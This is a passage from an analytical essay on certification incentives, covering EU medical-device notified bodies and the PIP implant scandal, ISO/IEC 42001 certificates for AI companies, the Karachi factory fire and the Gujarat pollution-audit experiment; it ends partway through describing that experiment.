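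The manufacturer compiles a technical file on the device's design, tests and clinical evidence. It then applies to any notified body in the EU whose designation covers that type of device, signs a contract and pays. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, which includes its procedures for purchasing, production and complaints. For the riskiest devices, it also examines each device's technical file. A certificate currently lasts up to five years, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and the notified body returns for an audit at least once a year. The certificate allows the manufacturer to sell the device in every member state.

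A manufacturer can therefore shop for a lenient notified body. As with the European privacy seals, it can also shop for a lenient country, because each state supervises the notified bodies it designates. A national authority that tolerates a weak notified body keeps the certification business in its own country, while most of the patients at risk live elsewhere. A strict authority can't fully protect its own residents, because their hospitals may buy devices certified in another country.

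### Thirteen inspections

PIP asked TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, to certify its implants. TÜV approved a design that specified medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, PIP sold almost a million implants with defective gel between 2001 and 2010. About 30,000 women in France received them, and more than 18,000 later had them removed.

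TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. Its task was to audit the quality system and check the design on paper. The law at the time, Directive 93/42, allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products, but did not require them to do either. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP used the notice to hide the industrial gel.

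The French health products agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, about two months after TÜV's last visit. After receiving reports that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often, the agency sent inspectors to the factory, where they found the industrial silicone. PIP became insolvent, and a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

The certificate failed because TÜV never checked what was inside the implants on sale. No court has found that TÜV knew about the fraud, so PIP is not a proven case of capture. Incentives still matter because they affect how thoroughly a certifier checks. Surprise visits and laboratory tests cost money and annoy the client, and a certifier that skips them loses nothing until someone else discovers the problem, which took about nine years in this case.

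### What a notified body owes patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. Since PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices and seen how little approved gel the company was buying. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what Directive 93/42 required of a notified body.

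The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, had reached a similar view, according to a court press release (European Court of Justice, 2016).

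Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the judges confirmed the purpose of notified bodies as protecting the end users of devices. But the judges left it to national courts to decide whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body. Under the ruling, a certifier's duty to act starts when it has evidence of a defect, which gives it little reason to look for that evidence.

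National courts disagreed for years about TÜV's liability in the PIP case. By 2015, every German court that had decided a PIP case had ruled for TÜV, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In France, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in November 2013 for failing in its duties of control and vigilance. It awarded provisional payments to 1,700 women, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV paid €5.8 million. In a separate case, a Paris court found that the alleged fault had not been proven. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon ruling and held that TÜV had met its obligations.

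The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, ordered a new trial in October 2018. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Paris appeal court found TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010. On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation ruled on four appeal decisions and upheld the central finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. TÜV's liability is therefore settled in France, but the compensation each woman receives depends on her own case.

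The prospect of such a late judgment may do little to make auditors more careful. Nearly 17 years passed between September 2006 and the final ruling. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a euro of damages paid after 17 years is worth 0.9^17, or about 17 cents, on the day of the audit.

### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP deceived its notified body, but in 2012 reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and the British newspaper the *Daily Telegraph* gave notified bodies a dossier that disclosed a serious problem. The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and invented a metal-on-metal hip implant, the Changi TMH, copying the design of one that had been recalled worldwide over safety concerns. Medindia reported that, according to the dossier, tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

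The reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies then operating and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The 14 were in five countries. These are the responses that stood out:

- Slovakia: the hip received provisional approval.
- Czech Republic: the hip again received provisional approval. A representative said that the notified body was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that the fee depended on whether the device passed.
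- South Korea: the search for a certificate also led to an office in Seoul. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting there with an organization that offered to certify products for Europe.
- Other contacts: some competed openly for the business. According to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, the advice on offer included how to package products made elsewhere as locally manufactured.

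The Mesh Medical Device News Desk quoted Deborah Cohen, the *BMJ*'s investigations editor, as saying that many notified bodies had described themselves as "cheap and fast." The investigators concluded that most were reluctant to demand clinical data.

Provisional approval is not a certificate, and a full assessment might have led to a refusal. The reporters also pursued some notified bodies further than others, so their results don't show what share of the 78 would have certified the hip. But a manufacturer needs only one notified body to certify its device. If each had an independent 10% chance of passing a bad device, then by the shopping formula a manufacturer willing to try 14 of them would succeed 77% of the time. A fee that depends on the verdict makes this worse by giving the certifier a direct financial stake in its decision.

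### Stricter rules

The European Commission responded to the PIP scandal in 2013 by recommending that notified bodies make an unannounced visit to every manufacturer at least once every three years. It also began sending its own experts and experts from other member states to help national authorities assess notified bodies. Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), gave both measures a stronger legal basis and required every notified body to apply for designation again. Several of its rules address the weaknesses that PIP and the fictitious hip exposed.

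| Weakness | Rule in the MDR |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers had time to prepare for visits | Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices |
| A national authority could designate a weak notified body | The Commission and experts from other member states take part in a joint assessment before designation |
| A manufacturer could hide an earlier refusal | Manufacturers may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications |
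| Auditors could grow close to a client | As a general rule, a lead auditor may attend a manufacturer's audits for no more than three consecutive years |
| Notified bodies could misjudge clinical evidence | For certain high-risk devices, an independent expert panel gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment |

The duty to disclose refusals addresses certificate shopping more directly than anything in the GDPR's certification rules. But manufacturers still pay the notified body, and may still choose a lenient one for their first application.

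The minimum of one unannounced visit every five years is weaker than the one every three years that the Commission recommended in 2013. Suppose a surprise visit has an even chance of exposing a fraud like PIP's, which lasted about nine years. With a visit every three years, a notified body would make three visits in that time and have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of missing the fraud. The five-year rule guarantees only one visit, which would have a 50% chance of missing it. The even chance is a guess, but at any rate of detection the longer interval misses more fraud.

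### Fewer notified bodies and longer queues

The new designation process was slow. There were 78 notified bodies in 2012, but only 18 were designated under the MDR by 2020, and 51 by December 2025, when the Commission proposed revising the regulation. The table uses figures from the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. Its members handle most of the market. The last three columns cover only those members, and the totals appear to be cumulative.

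| Year | Notified bodies designated under the MDR | Applications | Certificates | Certificates as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | 11% |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 19% |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 25% |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 34% |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 46% |

The share rose every year, so notified bodies were coping better. But the number of applications without a certificate also rose, from about 1,500 in 2020 to more than 11,000 in 2024. Some of the increase reflects Team-NB's growth from 16 to 39 designated members, and some applications must have been refused or withdrawn, but the queue was still long.

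Lawmakers repeatedly postponed the MDR's deadlines. The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024, but manufacturers that meet certain conditions can now rely on them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. The European Commission blames both the low number of notified bodies at the start and manufacturers that were not ready for the stricter requirements.

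Manufacturers probably discontinued some older devices. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, inferred this by comparing demand for MDR certificates with the roughly 21,000 product certificates valid under the old directives. The MDR requires certificates for more types of device, so there should otherwise have been more applications. Some discontinued devices may have been unsafe, while others may have been good products that sold too few units to justify a new assessment.

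### Did assurance improve?

The European Commission's evaluation of the MDR supports both sides. It found that the regulation strengthened safety requirements and improved oversight of notified bodies, but also imposed disproportionate costs and made some devices less available, especially innovative and niche ones. The evidence for the costs is better than the evidence for the benefits, though the *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that data were limited and that both were difficult to quantify. The Commission also wrote that incomplete and unevenly assessed clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the rules meet their safety objectives.

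The most useful outcome data would be a comparison of injuries, recalls and serious incidents among similar devices certified under the old and new rules. The evaluation covers the period up to the end of 2024, when many devices were still on sale under the old rules, so it was early to look for a difference. Better reporting could also make devices certified under the new rules look more dangerous by revealing more incidents. Eudamed, the EU database for information on devices and certificates, is still coming into use in stages.

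Counts of withdrawn certificates are a poor measure of how often notified bodies act against their clients. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports 1,090 withdrawals in 2025. The reasons include failed unannounced audits, negative assessments and problems that manufacturers did not correct, which suggests that notified bodies do sometimes act against clients. But they also include unpaid bills, discontinued products and moves to another notified body, and the survey does not break the total down by reason.

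The shortage of capacity at notified bodies may have made them more independent. A notified body with a queue of manufacturers has less to fear from failing a client, because it can quickly replace one that leaves. A manufacturer that has waited a year for an assessment will also hesitate to start again elsewhere. But makers of sound devices have to wait in the same queue, and the gain in independence will shrink as capacity grows.

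On balance, the MDR probably improved assurance. Surprise visits and the duty to disclose refusals close gaps that manufacturers are known to have exploited or could easily have exploited, and joint assessments make it harder for one lenient country to undermine the rest. But this is inferred from how the rules work, and nobody has measured how many injuries they prevented. The shortage is well documented, though at least part of it came from making every notified body requalify at once rather than from the continuing controls.

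Those controls also leave the basic commercial relationship in place. Erik Vollebregt, a medical technology lawyer, argues in Medtech Insight's *Why Notified Bodies Are Now The Focus Of Centralized Oversight Efforts* that notified bodies exercise delegated state authority. He wants more regulation of the market for their services.

### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR. It estimated that its simplification measures would save more than €3 billion a year, but did not carry out a formal impact assessment. The proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with risk-based periodic reviews. It would also reduce the role of notified bodies in assessing low- and medium-risk devices, and move some devices, including some software, into lower risk classes. The Commission also wants its own experts and those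 of other member states to take a larger part in monitoring notified bodies.

Notified bodies would make fewer unannounced visits and could more often replace visits with remote audits, according to the Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations*. Fees would fall by at least 50% for the smallest manufacturers and at least 25% for other small ones. The Finnish association warns that these discounts could concentrate the work in a few large notified bodies, because most clients are small or medium-sized. Lower fees would also leave a notified body with less future income to lose if it granted a false pass, unless its costs fell too.

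Notified bodies object to much of this. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* summarizes an open letter they sent to EU lawmakers in July 2026. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that authorities would often discover defects only after a suspicion arose or someone had been hurt. It also said the changes endangered the notified bodies' finances, so the objection is partly commercial. The association also wants the EU's AI Act to keep applying to medical devices, which could bring the same notified bodies more work.

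The revision was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, the European Parliament's health committee voted to keep most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their joint position on 8 December. Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, complains in its statement *MDR-Reform* that this position retains some recertification. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text.

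Much of the disagreement is about when to make surprise visits. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), which covers diagnostic tests, would tie the frequency of audits, including unannounced ones, to risk. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, also favors targeting scrutiny based on risk, a company's compliance history and signals from devices already in use. Targeting would save effort at well-run companies, but it could also have meant fewer visits to PIP. PIP's compliance history was spotless through 13 inspections, so a notified body that relied on it would have visited less often, at least until enough implants had ruptured to raise an alarm. Requiring a minimum number of random visits to every maker of high-risk devices would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the accuracy of earlier audits.

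## ISO management-system certificates, from ISO 9001 to ISO/IEC 42001

When TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, it examined a management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records an organization uses to pursue a goal. ISO 9001 sets requirements for managing quality, ISO 14001 for managing environmental effects, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, for managing AI. ISO's survey counted about 1.27 million valid ISO 9001 certificates and 530,000 ISO 14001 certificates in 2022.

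None of the three standards sets a level of performance that a product or factory must reach. A company with an ISO 14001 certificate needs environmental objectives and a system for pursuing them, but it largely chooses the objectives itself. Certificates might still predict good conduct, and researchers have tested this for the two older standards.

### One certification, step by step

Suppose the vendor of the tumour-detection software wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first proposes a scope, which doesn't have to include every product it sells. The scope might include the scan-reading product but leave out a chatbot. But the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, the checklist that India's accreditation board uses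 to review certifiers.

A certificate's scope can also exclude some customers. EY CertifyPoint's (2026) ISO 9001 certificate for Google Cloud's quality management covers only software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers.

In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors read the vendor's documents, including its AI policy, its risk assessment and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and justifies any it has left out. In stage 2, they interview people, observe processes and inspect records to check whether staff follow those documents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, puts stage 1 at one or two days and stage 2 at about one to three weeks, depending on the scope.

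If the auditors find a major failure to meet the standard, the vendor must correct it before getting the certificate. If the certifier can't verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor failure, the vendor needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. A vendor that falls short at first can therefore fix the problem and pass with the same certifier, so it has less reason to shop around than in the simple model of repeated attempts.

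Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier conducts a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, at least once each calendar year, and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

The certifier agrees the dates of each visit with the client beforehand and names the auditors, so that the client can object to any of them. A guide, usually from the client, accompanies each auditor unless both sides agree otherwise. The certifier may come at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or follow up a suspension, but the rules require no minimum number of unannounced visits. The EU's medical-device law requires at least one every five years.

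Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the vendor skipped a required safety test for 5% of its software updates, and the auditors inspect the records of 20 updates chosen at random. The probability that they miss every skipped test is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This assumes the records are genuine, but clients of the compliance-software company Delve allegedly received fabricated material for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. EY CertifyPoint (2021) cited the limits of sampling on an earlier certificate for Google and stated that the certificate was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organization.

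### Who supervises the certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose principles describe a paying client as a threat to impartiality, sets the rules for certifiers of every kind of management system. Certifiers may not sell consultancy on management systems or carry out internal audits for the clients they certify. They must also review their sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise their judgment. NABCB's checklist contains no limit on the share of income from one client, although a client's share of profit determined the outcome in the simplified model of capture.

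An accreditation body checks that a certifier follows these rules. It reviews the certifier's procedures and sends staff to watch some audits. Most countries have one main accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or RvA in the Netherlands, while the United States has several, including ANAB and IAS. These bodies evaluate one another and agree to recognize one another's work, chiefly through the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a customer page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that certificates from its ANAB-accredited certifier, Schellman, are therefore valid in every country with an IAF member.

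Mutual recognition spares a company from buying a separate certificate in each country. It also gives a certificate issued under a lenient accreditation body the same formal standing as one issued under a strict body, much as a medical-device certificate from any EU state gives access to the whole EU market. Peer evaluation should narrow the differences between accreditation bodies, but evaluators have some reason to avoid harsh criticism because other members will evaluate them in turn.

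A certifier doesn't need accreditation unless a law or contract requires an accredited certificate. Anyone can buy an ISO standard, audit a company against it and sell the company a certificate. An unaccredited certifier may still do careful work, especially for a new standard that accreditation bodies aren't yet ready to handle. But no outside body has checked its auditors, and a buyer who sees "ISO certified" on a website may not know to ask whether the certifier is accredited.

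BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and pointed out that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, many of them also AI developers. BSI is not neutral. It is Britain's national standards body, convened British experts who helped write the rules for AI certifiers, and sells certificates in competition with the firms it warned about.

Accreditation does little to expose certificate shopping. An applicant must tell the certifier about its sites, its outsourced processes and any consultants who helped it prepare. NABCB's checklist does not require the applicant to disclose earlier refusals, and confidentiality rules prevent the first certifier from volunteering that information. Medical-device manufacturers have to disclose earlier refusals, so such a requirement is possible.

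### Whether certified companies behave better

Certified companies could differ from others for two reasons. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification (selection), or certification may change how companies behave (causation). Suppose uncertified factories emit 100 units of pollution for a given output and certified ones emit 85. If the certified factories would have emitted 90 without certification, it caused only 5 units of the 15-unit difference. A customer choosing a supplier can still use the whole difference, but a government that required all factories to get certified could expect a reduction of at most about 5 units, and probably less, because reluctant factories would put in less effort.

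In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. The result held after they controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and adjusted for the possibility that environmental performance itself influenced the decision to seek certification. Selection alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the researchers could not assign certificates at random, and a new manager who cared about pollution might have both cut emissions and sought the certificate.

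David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001 in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings also grew faster at adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

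Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, such as size or industry, but not differences in ambition. A company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for a certificate that large customers ask for. Part of the growth may also have come from those customers buying more because of the certificate. That would benefit the company, but it would not show that its products had improved. The small fall in injuries is closer to a measure of conduct, but it is the weakest of the results.

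Averages also hide large differences among certified companies. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, examined how thoroughly facilities certified to ISO 14001 had implemented the standard, and found that some made little use of its procedures. Facilities that implemented the standard well performed better environmentally after certification than those that implemented it poorly. All of them had passed an audit, so the audits evidently did not separate the two groups.

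This finding affects how to read the other two studies. If half of certified facilities cut emissions by 10% and the other half changed nothing, the average reduction would be 5%, and a study could correctly report that certification works. But a customer could not tell from a supplier's certificate which half that supplier belonged to.

In a survey of 172 ISO-certified firms in China, Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) found that firms chose how seriously to implement a standard based on what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. A certificate therefore seems to work best when the customer doesn't rely on it alone, which weakens the idea that one examination can serve every buyer.

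### The certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi that supplied the German discount retailer KiK, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits prevented many from escaping. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international labour standard that requires, among other things, a safe workplace. A local partner firm had inspected the factory for RINA.

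The Karachi case is harder to excuse than TÜV's failure at PIP, because PIP could hide the evidence before each visit. The Karachi factory's managers could have unlocked doors for an inspector, but bars on windows are difficult to hide. SA8000 also covers working conditions directly, so nobody can excuse the failure by saying the certificate concerned only paperwork. RINA denied responsibility, and in 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of setting the fire. Whoever started it, a workplace safety audit should have checked that the workers had a way out.

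One factory can't show how often audits fail, but this case weakens the argument that reputation keeps certifiers honest. The failure met the conditions that argument depends on: everyone could see it, it came within weeks, and the certifier's name was on the certificate. RINA still survived. It had begun as a ship-classification society and had many other lines of business, so lost trust in its labour audits put only part of its income at risk. RINA was also accredited for SA8000, but accreditation had not prevented the mistake.

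### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality and information for users, and the company decides which ones it needs to address its risks. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls."

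An auditor at the tumour-software vendor would look for a risk assessment that covers missed tumours and for a person responsible for that risk. The auditor might then pick several software updates and check that the vendor tested each one as its own procedure requires, and that someone acted on complaints from hospitals. Software that misses 15% of tumours can pass these checks if the procedure allows that rate and the vendor has documented why it accepts it. A good auditor would question such a target, but could not overrule it, because the standard sets no maximum rate.

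The auditor does not run the software on a set of scans. Similarly, an auditor of a company that makes general-purpose models does not measure how often a model invents facts, whether it treats groups of people differently, or whether users can get it to help with an attack. The records the auditor samples may include the company's own measurements. From these the auditor can learn that the company tests its models, and perhaps what it found, but still depends on the company's choice of tests.

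Clients may withhold confidential evidence, such as source code or raw data. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will do so, and must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, it must refuse to go ahead. This is a sensible rule for a management system, because an auditor can often check that a review took place without seeing the code under review. But it also shows that the audit is far from an examination of the model.

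A management-system certificate does not prove legal compliance. NABCB's checklist repeats a note from ISO/IEC 17021-1 that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit." European standards bodies published a separate quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act in July 2026. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says that this standard and ISO/IEC 42001 are not substitutes for each other.

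### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general rules for certifiers with requirements specific to AI management systems. BSI presented it partly as a response to a shortage of qualified auditors. Every auditor now needs:

- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
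- experience of at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems of some kind within the past five years

The audit team as a whole must know about risk assessment, bias, data quality, machine learning and the legal obligations that apply to AI. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. A general quality auditor with only a new checklist would not meet these requirements. They are still modest for auditing a company at the frontier of AI research, where an auditor with one year of experience with AI systems might have less than the most junior person they interview. The certifier can bring in technical experts, who work under an auditor's direction.

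An auditor who leads a team should have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, experience of three information-security audits can replace this. The concession was probably unavoidable, since a new standard has no experienced auditors, but it means that many early certificates come from people who were still learning to audit against the standard.

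ISO/IEC 42006 widens the ban on consultancy. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not get around the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. It may not outsource audits, which would rule out an arrangement like the one between RINA and its local partner in Karachi. It must follow set rules for calculating the length of an audit, which makes it harder to win clients by offering a quicker one. Each certificate must state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services.

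Under these rules, the client still hires the certifier and can take its next three-year contract elsewhere. The ban on consultancy does remove the kind of additional income that allegedly influenced Arthur Andersen at Enron, and the rules on audit time restrict one way certifiers can compete on leniency.

### What companies announce and what auditors certified

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered Amazon Bedrock (through which customers use AI models), Amazon Q Business (an assistant for companies), and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. AWS describes the result more broadly on its page for customers, saying that an outside auditor has confirmed that AWS is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in AI. That statement refers to the whole company, but AWS explains further down the page that the certificate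 covers its AI management process for a specified set of services.

Google went further in its announcement, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, in which Manfra (2024) told customers that the certificate gave further assurance that Google's AI services meet industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations." The title describes a commitment as certified, but auditors cannot certify a commitment, and the certificate covers a management system. Google Cloud's compliance page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as the certificate's scope, but describes the products themselves as certified. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to forbid clients from implying that a management-system certificate covers a product. Google's wording is at least hard to reconcile with that rule, and certifiers are supposed to act when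 their clients refer to certification misleadingly.

Microsoft describes its certifications more precisely on some pages than on others. The headline of one announcement says that Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot achieved certification, which makes it sound as though the models had passed a test. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, which covers a separate certificate, is more precise. It names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services in scope and says that customers need their own assessor to evaluate how they use those services. Microsoft also lets customers read the audit report, which is much more informative than a certification logo.

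Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation of a "comprehensive framework" for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems. It said the framework included rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. The announcement correctly says that the certificate is for a management system, but does not say which products that system covers. A later Anthropic help article on commercial products, such as Claude for Work, lists the certificate and refers users of consumer products elsewhere. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either, so a customer has to look up the certificate itself in Anthropic's online Trust Center.

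Companies also advertise clean results. Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, reported no findings in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, auditors of Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded no failures and no suggestions for improvement for the second audit in a row. These results are plausible because large cloud companies have had certified management systems for years and employ specialists to maintain them, but lenient auditors could have produced the same results. An auditor who occasionally published a serious finding about a large client would give outsiders better evidence of independence than several perfect results.

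### The market in 2026

AWS, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all obtained their first certificates between November 2024 and March 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Several certifiers now have accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, including these:

| Certifier | Accreditation body | When |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman | ANAB | By November 2024 |
| Mastermind | IAS | By March 2025 |
| BSI | RvA and UKAS; later ANAB | By November 2025; March 2026 |
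| ISOQAR | UKAS | By March 2026 |
| LRQA | UKAS | After BSI |

BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman already had accreditation from ANAB and had certified AWS and Anthropic, so BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (27 January 2026) is wrong to call BSI's accreditation the world's first. The date of BSI's accreditation is uncertain, since CEPA places the decision in January 2026 but BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025. UKAS has since finished its pilot programme and, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, handles applications as routine work.

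The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is harder to establish. Certifiers must confirm the status of a particular certificate to anyone who asks, but they don't have to publish a list of clients. The IAF's online database, which includes Google's certificate, is also more useful for checking one company than for counting them all. Surveys of interest are a poor substitute for a count. BSI reported in 2025 that 26% of business leaders said their organizations were taking steps to align with the standard, but a company can do that without hiring an auditor.

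### Buyer's signal or marketing label

The argument for the certificate is that buyers currently have little else to rely on. CEPA calls it AI's first global trust mark and argues that governments have struggled to offer an alternative, as the EU has postponed some of its most demanding rules for high-risk AI and the United States relies largely on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Preparing for the audit may itself be useful to a small company. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing risk, security and privacy.

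Many companies lack that structure. In a survey that BSI published in 2025, only 22% of business leaders said their organization had an established AI governance programme. Suppose the same is true of AI vendors, all of them apply for certification, and auditors pass 95% of those with a real programme. If auditors also pass 5% of those without one, about 84% of certified vendors have a real programme. If they pass 20% of those without one, the share falls to 57%. That is still well above 22%, so the certificate is informative, but a buyer who took it as proof would be wrong almost half the time. Nobody has measured how often auditors pass AI vendors without a real programme, but Aravind and Christmann's findings on ISO 14001 suggest that the rate isn't negligible.

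The argument that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates don't distinguish companies is strongest for the largest ones. A hospital choosing between AWS, Google and Microsoft learns almost nothing from the certificate, because all three have one. People also don't always keep track of which companies are certified. CEPA lists OpenAI among them, yet neither OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) nor OpenAI's *Trust Portal* mentions ISO/IEC 42001, although both list certificates for information security and privacy. If a specialist in technology policy can credit OpenAI with a certificate it doesn't claim in either place, the certificate can't be doing much to set its competitors apart.

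The certificate is therefore most useful when a buyer does not know the vendor and would otherwise have to take its internal controls on trust, provided that the certifier is accredited and the scope includes the product being sold. In the companies' announcements it serves mainly as marketing, because they tend to present an audit of procedures as a judgment on products or on the company's character. A hospital can learn more from the same audit by asking the vendor for the scope, the statement of applicability and the full report.

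## Who picks and pays the inspector: pollution audits in Gujarat and vehicle tests in New York

Outsiders rarely know whether a clean audit report reflects a good client or a lenient auditor, because nobody repeats the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They measured industrial pollution again after the auditors had left, and at half of the plants they also changed who chose and paid the auditor.

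### The ordinary audit market

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sent their report to both the plant and the regulator.

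The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified every audit team every two years and could disqualify auditors for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Audits typically sold for less than a proper one cost, a sign that these safeguards were not working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and people in the market said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably made up readings without taking samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy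 could charge more, so reputation had some value even in this market, but evidently too little to keep audits accurate.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to a sample of ordinary plants without warning. These teams measured the same pollutants as the auditors had, at the same points and with the same methods. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit and 7% above it. The repeat measurements found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

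The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. If plants had been spending only enough on filters to comply, both would have clustered there. The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the auditors' reports did. Auditors have no reason to hide that a plant is very clean, so they probably wrote down a safe figure instead of measuring.

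### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system with four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not dismiss a strict one.
- Fixed fee: the auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. This covered the cost of real sampling and left a small profit.
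- Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the probability but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
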